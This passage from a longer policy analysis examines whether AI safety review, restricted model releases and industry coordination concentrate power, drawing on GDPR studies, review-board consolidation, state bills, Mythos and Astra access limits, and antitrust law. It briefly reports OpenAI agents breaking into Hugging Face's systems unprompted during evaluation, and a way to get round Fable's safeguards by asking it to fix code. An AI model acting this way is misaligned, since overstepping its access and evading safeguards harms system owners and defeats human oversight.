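Concentration rose by a similar amount whether or not a site had a tool for requesting consent. This makes it seem unlikely that the rise came from users consenting more readily to share data with companies they had heard of, which was the explanation some theorists had expected. Websites chose the vendors, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that they may have preferred large ones because these had better products or seemed less legally risky. Websites' worries about legal risk could favour large firms even though regulators had given Google no seal of approval and didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020.

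The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, when the index for all vendors was only 0.6% above its starting point. In advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most, it was still 6.3% higher. Johnson and colleagues trusted the one-week results more, because other changes in the industry could explain more of the difference over a longer period. They also measured how many sites each vendor reached, not its revenue or prices.

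A later study suggests less harm to competition. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 publishers from May 2017 to December 2019, using reports from real users' browsers. They compared publishers subject to the GDPR with publishers that were not. The number of trackers (pieces of software that collect data about visitors) rose in both groups, but the GDPR kept it about four per publisher, or 14.79%, lower than it would otherwise have been. The researchers conclude that such a law can disrupt the market without necessarily increasing concentration.

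The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Johnson and colleagues found a sharp rise that had mostly disappeared after seven months. Miller and colleagues looked at a much longer period and had a control group, but they tracked far fewer sites in their main analysis. According to *Before and after GDPR* (2021), the distribution of trackers across mobile apps in the UK's Google Play store changed little, and Google and Facebook dominated both before and after. Some small companies that specialised in mobile advertising appeared able to compete with them.

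A rule that applies equally to everyone can help the largest firms, at least for a while, but the best-documented case doesn't show a large and permanent shift. The effect did last in advertising, and it might last in AI too, because an AI safety rule would presumably come with more scrutiny than most web vendors faced in 2018.

### When the reviewers consolidate

Review can also lead to concentration among the reviewers, as it has in research on people. In the US, most medical trials cannot start until they are approved by an institutional review board, a committee that checks whether a study treats its participants ethically. Universities and hospitals traditionally ran their own boards, so a trial at 50 hospitals could need 50 approvals, and each board could ask for different changes.

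Officials set out to reduce the duplication. From January 2018, the National Institutes of Health required the US studies it funded to use a single review board when several sites followed the same protocol. A similar requirement took effect in January 2020 for most other federally supported research across several institutions. The FDA proposed its own version in 2022.

Meanwhile, commercial boards were taking over much of the work. Independent boards are those outside the institutions that conduct the research. Their share of reviews of experimental drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to a January 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Many of these boards also merged, and two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, became the leading commercial providers.

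The single-board rule probably strengthened a trend that had other causes, such as sponsors' wish for a fast decision covering every site. The commercial share was growing years before 2018, and the rule applies to federally supported studies, whereas drug companies pay for many of the trials that commercial boards review.

The market for reviewers can become more concentrated without the drug market doing the same. Fifty reviews are a bigger burden for a small company than for Pfizer, so a small company plausibly gains most from needing only one. The GAO was examining federal oversight and did not test this.

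It found gaps in oversight. The FDA inspected roughly 130 of the approximately 2,300 boards in the US each year, and the health department's Office for Human Research Protections did three or four routine inspections. Neither agency had properly assessed whether it was inspecting enough boards, and the government had no settled way to measure how well the boards protected participants. Nearly half of reviews in one important field had moved to a handful of organisations, and officials couldn't say whether this made the reviews better or worse.

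AI auditing could follow the same pattern. Few people can competently test a frontier model, and a law that requires audits will make every large developer seek them at once. If large clients book up the best auditors, an entrant may have to wait or pay more. But the history of research boards also suggests that letting one audit count everywhere would be a cheap way to help entrants. If three states each required a separate $3 million audit, the small company in the earlier example would pay 45% of its revenue, and the large one 0.09%.

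### Thresholds in Illinois and New York

Some legislators have responded to the fourth premise by leaving small firms out. Under Illinois's SB 315, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must have an independent audit every year from 2028. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold for its main duties, which include publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents. Affiliates' revenue counts towards that threshold, and the Act covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

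This makes the fixed-cost argument a weak objection to either law. An audit costing $3 million would take 0.6% of revenue from the smallest company that had to buy one in Illinois. That is 20 times the share a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay, but it seems unlikely to drive anyone out of business. If audits turned out to cost far more, say $30 million, the smallest covered company would pay 6%, which might matter if it was already losing money. A start-up that succeeds does lose its exemption, but by then it has enough revenue to pay for an audit.

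Revenue thresholds can leave dangerous models unreviewed, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product could train a model as capable as any on the market and remain exempt from the Illinois audit. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered such a laboratory, since it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Later amendments replaced this spending threshold with one based on revenue. A spending threshold tracks risk more closely, but it is worse for competition because it can apply to new firms before they have earned anything.

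Sceptics of technology-specific law would do without both. *Law Proofing the Future* argues for relying on general law, such as the rules on negligence, contracts and fraud, because new statutes tend to entrench incumbents and go out of date. One advantage of general law is that a firm pays only if someone accuses it of causing harm. But a lawsuit that costs $3 million to defend also takes 15% of the small company's revenue, and no size threshold exempts small firms from being sued.

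### Costs that survive an exemption

A revenue threshold benefits independent open-weight developers. A group that gives its model away earns little from it and will probably stay below $500 million. Meta would still exceed the threshold, because its advertising revenue counts even if its model earns nothing.

Without an exemption, open-weight developers would be among the worst affected, since they have few sales from which to recover a fee. If a hundred groups each adapt an open-weight model and every version needs its own $3 million review, the reviews would total $300 million, which nobody is likely to pay. A workable rule would have to let the original review cover minor modifications, although some modifications remove safeguards, and a reviewer would want to see those. Open-weight developers do have one saving that others lack, because outsiders can test a published model without the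 developer's help or money.

Customers can also demand an audit from a company that the law exempts. Many American companies refuse to buy software from a supplier without a SOC 2 report, an outside accountant's assessment of how the supplier protects data, even where no law requires one. Customers could come to expect AI safety audits in the same way, as hospitals required ethics boards in the earlier example. The company with $20 million in revenue would then have to spend $3 million or lose those customers. The websites that kept Google in 2018 suggest that buyers worried about liability need little encouragement to choose the largest supplier.

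Still, an audit may be worth more to a small company than to a large one. A hospital already has some idea of what to expect from Google and may know nothing about a ten-person rival. In Carpenter's terms, the buyer's uncertainty hurts the rival, and a credible audit is one of the few quick ways to reduce it. Whether audits help or hurt entrants then depends mainly on price. A shorter audit for narrower models, or a public subsidy, could let small developers afford an audit and gain credibility that would otherwise take years to earn.

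Illinois may provide some evidence after 2028. If exempt developers start commissioning audits because customers insist on them, the statute's threshold will have protected them less than it appears to. The prices they pay, and whether they win contracts afterwards, would show whether the audits had kept them out of the market or helped them enter it.

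## When a model is judged too dangerous to release

Refusing to release a model keeps people outside the developer from using it, whereas a review fee makes it harder for a small company to sell its own. The critique's fifth premise describes how such a refusal could concentrate power. A review finds that a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. The developer then cancels or narrows the public release, while its staff and perhaps a few chosen partners keep using the full model. Even if the reviewers are entirely right about the danger, fewer people will have the capability than after an open release.

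### What the developer keeps

How much a refusal to release a model concentrates control depends on what the developer does with the model. In the table, "weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run their own copy.

| The developer's choice | Who can use the dangerous capability |
|---|---|
| Does not build the model | Nobody, until someone else builds one |
| Builds it and does not release it | The developer's staff, and anyone who steals it |
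| Releases it to selected users | The staff and those users |
| Sells a safeguarded version to everyone, without publishing the weights | The staff, and any customer who gets around the safeguards |
| Publishes the weights | Anyone with enough computing power |

A developer that keeps the weights has the full model however many customers it serves. Every kind of restriction concentrates access more than publishing the weights would. A restricted release also gives the developer and its partners a model that, at least for a while, nobody would have had if the developer hadn't built it.

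### GPT-2

OpenAI made the first well-known decision of this kind in February 2019. Its language model GPT-2 wrote text fluent enough that the company worried about fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published a small version and held back the largest. Howard, who wrote about the decision at the time, calls it controversial and unusual for that period. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, gave some outside researchers early access, and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

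By then, two computer science graduates had already trained and published a model of the same size. OpenAI therefore had exclusive control of such a model for only about six months, and the model was barely a product. It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm or the company had overestimated the danger.

### Mythos Preview and its partners

The stakes were higher in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic said it restricted the model because it expected such capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare (quoted in Willison, 2026).

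Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens, but offered up to $100 million in credits. It also offered $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

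Two months later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries that the first group had mostly left out, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose them after working with existing partners, open-source maintainers and the US government. It looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

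This is a sensible way to protect a lot of people quickly, but it favours incumbents. A company whose code matters to 100 million people is usually large. A start-up selling a competing product to 20,000 customers would not qualify, however many flaws its code had, and a cautious buyer would then have another reason to choose the large company. Anthropic kept access to the model narrow, but much of the benefit spread well beyond the partners, because fixing a flaw in Apple's or Cisco's products helps everyone who uses them, and start-ups run Linux too.

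Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if that meant only 200,000, the 200 organisations with Mythos Preview in June were about one in a thousand of them. The company said it could not yet release the model generally because, to its knowledge, nobody had built safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work.

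### Withholding functions instead of the model

By mid-June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public with such safeguards and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the later versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards block or limit its work in risky areas.

Outside those areas, the public seems to lose little. On one scientific research test, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic reports only Mythos's scores for cybersecurity, where the safeguards presumably make a much bigger difference.

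Access to the stronger version has also widened. Security teams and life scientists can apply through verification programmes, and the one for security teams also covers less capable models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic still decides which applicants pass, and no customer gets the weights.

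OpenAI made a similar division with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company said the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own rules. Two days later it began a limited rollout and planned to open the model to ChatGPT subscribers and business customers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes the company's plan to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI runs the programme, so defenders who want the stronger version depend on the company's judgement, as they do with Anthropic.

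In both cases the developer assessed the danger, drew the line and controlled the way round it.

### Howard's argument, step by step

In 2023 Howard predicted a split between a full model for insiders and a narrower service for the public. He was writing about rules that governments might impose, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI restricted these models themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

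1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless.
2. A regulator that insists on safe models must therefore limit the public to a narrow service.
3. The developer's staff keep the full model, which is far more powerful.
4. They use it to build better ones, so their lead grows.
5. Other people who want power then go after the full model. They can steal it, find a job that gives them access, or spend the $100 million or so that he thought it took to train one in 2023.
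6. To stop them, governments would have to watch what people do with their own computers, because volunteers can train a model together over the internet.

He concludes that the strongest AI would go to big companies, governments and organised crime, while law-abiding people made do with the narrow service.

The first premise is true, but the second follows only if the regulator demands a guarantee. A regulator could instead tolerate some risk, as regulators of cars and medicines do, and restrict only the models whose risk exceeds a limit.

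The third partly fits Mythos and Fable. Howard defines full access as being able to study and change the weights as well as use the model without safeguards. By that definition, only Anthropic has full access to Mythos, since even Microsoft and Google use it through a service. The concentration is therefore worse than a list of 200 organisations suggests. But the public version is also much better than the narrow service he feared, at least for people with no interest in hacking or biology.

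The later premises partly undercut the fourth. If thieves can easily copy a model and volunteers can train one at home, no developer will keep a growing lead for long. Howard could reply that theft helps criminals and spies, but not schools or small businesses that obey the law. That reply is coherent, but it is more about who gets the technology than how many people do.

Howard wants governments to regulate uses instead of development, because a model cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. This has become harder to defend since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while still under internal evaluation, as Tom's Hardware notes. He could fairly say that a test is a kind of use, but a law that applied only once a company connected a model to a product would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

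His argument about defence is stronger. He says society would be safer if many experts could use the best models to look for threats, since most people would use them to create and protect. Glasswing gives this some support. About 50 partners found thousands of flaws within two months, so 5,000 would presumably have found more. But Anthropic says that the slow part is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, not finding them. If so, many more searchers would mostly have added to the backlog of unpatched flaws, which attackers with the same model could have exploited. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but it is also what one would expect when a model finds flaws faster than people can fix them.

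Howard considers two futures. In one, AI stops improving, and licensing is unnecessary but does little harm beyond some regulatory capture. In the other, AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, and the gap between insiders and everyone else becomes intolerable. The models of 2026 raise a case he didn't discuss, in which a model is dangerous in a few fields and an ordinary product in the rest. A developer can withhold the dangerous functions and sell the others, so the public loses much less.

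### The case for restricting access

In the white paper that Howard was answering, Anderljung and colleagues start from three claims: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread quickly. One of their examples is LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites.

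One proposal is to match the restriction to the assessed risk. A model with no severe risks would face no extra limits. If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer might keep the weights away from high-risk parties and monitor the model for perhaps a year. If a model was useful but also dangerous, the developer would check customers' identities, limit certain uses and watch for abuse. If nobody could make the risk acceptable, the developer would not release the model and would consider deleting it.

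Deletion matters for the fifth premise because a developer that deleted a dangerous model would gain nothing from refusing to release it. Deletion would be the best answer to Howard, but developers have little reason to choose it. They would lose a very expensive asset. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and a developer who believes that will see little safety benefit in deleting its own.

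The white paper compares withholding a model to an embargo in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the affected company and keep quiet until it has had time to publish a fix. Glasswing follows this practice fairly closely. The comparison supports the case for withholding a model because an embargo is temporary, and so is the advantage it gives insiders. It works less well for biology. A software company can fix a flaw in weeks, but nobody can patch the human body, so a restriction on designing pathogens might have no natural end.

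Anderljung and colleagues concede that licensing could centralise power. They propose action against abuses of market dominance and support for wide access to low-risk systems, but neither remedy would give outsiders access to the high-risk system that Howard worries about. A competition authority could, for example, stop a developer from offering a restricted model only to customers who bought its other products. But if it ordered the developer to give everyone access to the model, it would overrule the safety review.

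They also consider licences for development as well as release, which would cover insiders' use of a model. One reason is that companies test and use models internally first, and might never release some of them. Howard objects that a development licence would make it even harder for new companies to enter the field, and he is right. But a review that applies only at release doesn't cover how the developer's own staff use a model. If insiders with a powerful model are the danger, someone outside the company needs to see what they are doing.

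### Asawa and Gonzalez's third path

By 2026 the two sides had become entrenched. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, the academic AI researchers Asawa and Gonzalez call the choice between them a false dichotomy. They accept each side's main concern: recent models have made it easier to find weaknesses in software and may help people make biological weapons, but broad restrictions would leave a few unelected people in charge of a technology that everyone depends on.

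They don't think open weights solve this. Nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on a model once its weights are public, so they expect governments to ban open models as capable as Mythos. Weaker open models would be safe enough to publish but leave the leading companies' power intact.

Their alternative is a new kind of public-interest institution, a nonprofit with enough computing power and talent to work at the frontier and permanent backing from governments, industry and philanthropists. It would do its own research, train people and advise policymakers, who now rely heavily on the companies they are meant to regulate. Trusted outside researchers might get secure access to the inner workings of commercial models, under rules that the developer could not change at will. They compare this to patents, which give an inventor temporary protection in exchange for publishing how the invention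 works.

The proposal would spread knowledge about the strongest models more than access to them. A few hundred researchers might learn what these models can do, and legislators could ask them instead of the developer. That would reduce the companies' political power. But the public would still have only the restricted version, and someone would have to choose the trusted researchers. Asawa and Gonzalez admit that the leading laboratories started with similar ideals and then needed investors' money. They think permanent funding would prevent this from happening again, but some of it would come from the industry, and the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising. They present the idea as a sketch, and it's more convincing as an argument for outside expertise than as a way to share capability.

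### The government as a second gatekeeper

Hatheway objects that decisions like the one on Mythos depend on which chief executive happens to be in charge. The government could instead review models before release. On 4 May 2026 The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to design such a system. In one version, the National Security Agency, the White House's cyber office and the director of national intelligence would oversee the reviews. The next day the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway thinks a review staffed by intelligence officials and influenced by large companies would be no better than leaving the decision to executives.

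President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on vetting AI models on 21 May because he feared the text would make the US lose its lead over China, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. He signed a version on 2 June. An earlier draft had given the government 90 days with each model, and the final one gave it up to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

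Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that its section on this process does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

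Critics objected mostly to the choice of partners. The order gives no criteria for choosing them (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*). According to WSGR Data Advisor, developers would also have little chance of challenging a designation, because the record is classified and the order sets no standard. An official said in August that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House still had not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

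Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but told CBN that giving the NSA's director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent". He feared that the government would use that discretion against companies it had quarrelled with. Anthropic was an obvious potential target. Shortly before the Mythos launch, the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and the company had sued.

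Two gatekeepers will usually admit fewer people than one. If the developer and officials would each independently accept 60% of applicants, and both must agree, only 36% get in. Control over the decision is less concentrated because neither can admit anyone alone, but access is more concentrated. A government can also widen access. The same order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A company that sells to the largest customers first might take years to reach these organizations.

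Ten days after the order, the government used a stronger power than voluntary review. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received an export control directive. The directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company cut off every customer from both models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

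Anthropic's account is the main source for the government's reasons, since the letter gave no details. The company believed officials had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said other public models could do the same without any trick. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with official approval.

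The directive cut off access to the models for the public, vetted partners and even some of the developer's staff, whereas none of the companies' own restrictions had cut off staff. Americans at Anthropic could presumably keep using them. An official power to recall a model reduces the developer's control over it without necessarily giving anyone else the capability. It also gives considerable political power to whoever orders the recall.

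### How long the head start lasts

A restriction concentrates a capability only until someone else offers it. The most recent estimate, from a September 2026 Mozilla report cited by Tom's Hardware, put open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, a smaller gap than before.

Let *I* be the number of months the developer's staff use a model before anyone else gets it. Let *R* be the further time until the developer releases the full capability, and *L* the time until an open-weight model matches it. The insiders' head start over the public is then

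*H* = *I* + min(*R*, *L*).

If the staff have the model for two months, the developer plans to restrict it for a further year, and an open-weight equivalent arrives four months into the restriction, the head start is six months. For the last eight months of the restriction, anyone willing to use the open model has an equivalent.

If open models trail by four months, as Mozilla estimated, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared by about August 2026. In June, Anthropic forecast that other AI companies in general would match it sometime between December 2026 and June 2027. The later dates may be more accurate, because Mozilla's estimate concerns models' general ability, and open models could be further behind at finding software flaws. Restricting a model may also lengthen the lag, because some developers train their models partly on the output of stronger ones, which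 they can't do without access. In 2023, for example, Stanford researchers used text from one of OpenAI's models to train a cheap imitation of ChatGPT.

A head start of about six months is long enough to fix a lot of software and seems too short to secure a market. But developers keep building new models. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within the year. If open-weight models stay four months behind, each restriction soon becomes pointless, but insiders always have something that nobody else does.

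Howard predicted that their lead would grow. The narrowing gap is only weak evidence against him, because the US never adopted the licensing he warned about. Comparisons of public models also miss any that a developer uses only internally, such as one it has decided not to sell. If insiders were pulling ahead, the first signs would probably appear in those models, which outsiders cannot test.

The estimate also assumes that people can use the open models. On the day of the June order, OpenAI called for mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* argues that this would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut Chinese open models out of the American market. If that happened, a law-abiding American company would have to wait until the developer chose to release the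 full capability, while a criminal abroad could download the open equivalent after about four months.

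## Joint review and coordination among leading AI companies

A developer that holds back a dangerous model loses its head start once a competitor offers something as good. If the leading developers agreed on when to train and release their models, they could keep their head starts longer and stay in front together. The critique's sixth premise is that joint review gives them a reason to make such agreements. In 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a plan for overseeing the most capable models, and six companies signed a third at the White House. The three plans involve very different amounts of coordination.

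### Hassabis's standards body

In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a federally overseen standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, must approve most of FINRA's new rules.

The new body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier-class, whichever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Developers would share frontier-class models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological threats, and whether it deceived people or tried to bypass its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would take part where national security was at stake. Sharing would be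 voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier-class models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US.

Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. The developers would also help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret from developers, who could otherwise train a model to do well on the tests without making it safer. He would put independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board, but he doesn't say how many seats they would have or who would choose them. FINRA's by-laws require public members to outnumber industry members on its board.

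Hassabis writes, in one clause of his essay, that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers if the situation became serious enough. This is the part of the essay that matters most for the sixth premise, because a body set up to test models would then also control how fast its funders compete. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the situation was serious enough.

Three days after Hassabis published the idea, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same model, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body working before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). But the version that companies were planning by the autumn would reportedly start without federal supervision.

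The history of American stockbroking shows why supervision matters, and also that it can fail. The New York Stock Exchange regulated its own members for most of its history and set minimum commissions that they had to charge. The SEC gained power over those rates in 1934 but let brokers keep fixed commissions until 1975. That year, in Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange, the Supreme Court ruled against an investor who had sued over the commissions, because the SEC's authority over them took them outside antitrust law. For four decades, supervision did not stop brokers from fixing prices and protected them from antitrust suits while they did so, but the SEC finally ended the practice. A joint review body with no supervisor would have nobody to end price fixing or similar conduct, though it would also lack that protection in court.

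### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he doesn't propose to stop training. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

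Amodei's first step is to place outside evaluators permanently inside every frontier company, with the kind of access that employees have. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*.

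The second step raises questions of competition. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei conceded that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that he asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on pace. He also wrote that companies should voluntarily set standards together in the meantime, because laws take a long time to pass (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). The third step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as possible.

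Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers the time they need "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes the plan easier to accept, since a company is more likely to slow down if its rivals do too. But an arrangement that lets every leading company keep its advantage will tend to keep the same companies in the lead, which is close to what critics fear. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes this charge, and also argues that the rules would crush new companies that could not afford to comply. The argument about compliance costs is weaker, since Amodei's rules are for frontier companies, which can usually afford an evaluator, but this does not answer the charge that coordination would keep the same companies in the lead.

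His sequel of 30 November relies more on law and less on agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in some detail. They would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
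- A government agency, or testers it had approved, would test and audit models. Officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- After building a much more capable model, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Officials could extend the wait.
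- A model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or officials could stop its training or deployment.

This is closer to the Federal Aviation Administration than to FINRA. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had already used that comparison in July to contrast Amodei's and Hassabis's ideas. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, while Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body that would begin with voluntary tests. The difference matters for competition because, if officials set the limits, companies only have to obey them and don't need to agree with one another. Companies can also lobby together for a law that has officials set the limits, because American antitrust law generally permits joint lobbying.

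Others think Amodei's plan does too little. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Democratic congressman Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to impose one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate and argues that the company encourages others to race by racing itself. If they are right, voluntary coordination could slow development too little to make it safe while still getting the leading companies used to making decisions together.

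Legislation has become more likely since the midterm elections. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects a change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

### The four layers of the White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control, under which each company promises to:

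1. monitor its models during training and deployment for risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways
2. give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems
3. have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the same controls
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all of this and receive the reports.

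None of the four layers obliges a company to publish what its auditor finds. The accord also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both announce clean audits after being tested for quite different things. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court if a company breaks its promises, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

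The four layers involve hardly any coordination, since each company checks itself and picks its own auditor. The accord bears on the sixth premise mainly because the six large companies that signed it also promised to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. The signatories also said it might make sense to turn their commitments into law over time. If Congress did so, companies that had no part in writing the standards might have to follow them.

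Regular meetings could still be harmless. Discussing how to detect a model that is hiding its abilities would probably make everyone safer without fixing prices. The meetings could become harmful if the same people started discussing when each company planned to release its next model.

### Where cooperation becomes collusion

American antitrust law lets competitors talk to one another, but the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If one developer warns another about a new way to bypass safeguards, both can still make their own decisions about products and prices. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a 2014 joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

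If the same two developers agree that neither will release a model before June, customers can't buy sooner from whichever would have been ready first. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court could treat an agreement on pace as a deal among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Most forms of joint review fall between a warning and such a deal. The ratings below are rough because courts look closely at the details.

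| What competitors do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about attacks and failures | Low | Each still makes its own product decisions |
| Write safety tests together | Fairly low | Anyone can use a published test, but members could design one that a rival's product would fail |
| Have a shared body test their models | Low to moderate | Much depends on whether results and plans reach competitors |
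| Tell one another their release dates | Moderate to high | A company can take its time if it knows that nobody else is about to launch |
| Agree on release dates | High | Customers wait longer for products |
| Agree to limit training | High | The companies stop competing to build better models |

Companies that work together for a good purpose can still weaken competition. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers, alleging that their joint programme on pollution controls had become an agreement to delay installing them, and the companies settled that year. Working together on pollution had seemed like a public service, but it also spared each company the risk that a competitor would bring out a cleaner car first.

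A defence based on safety has failed too. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that competitors could not justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

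The legal risk depends on how a slowdown comes about as well as on what it achieves. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers would stop work when tests found dangerous capabilities. In the first, pausing is voluntary and the public puts pressure on developers. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires developers to pause. All four could produce the same pause, but the versions built on an agreement carry the greatest antitrust risk, while the statutory one carries little.

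### The dispute over a waiver

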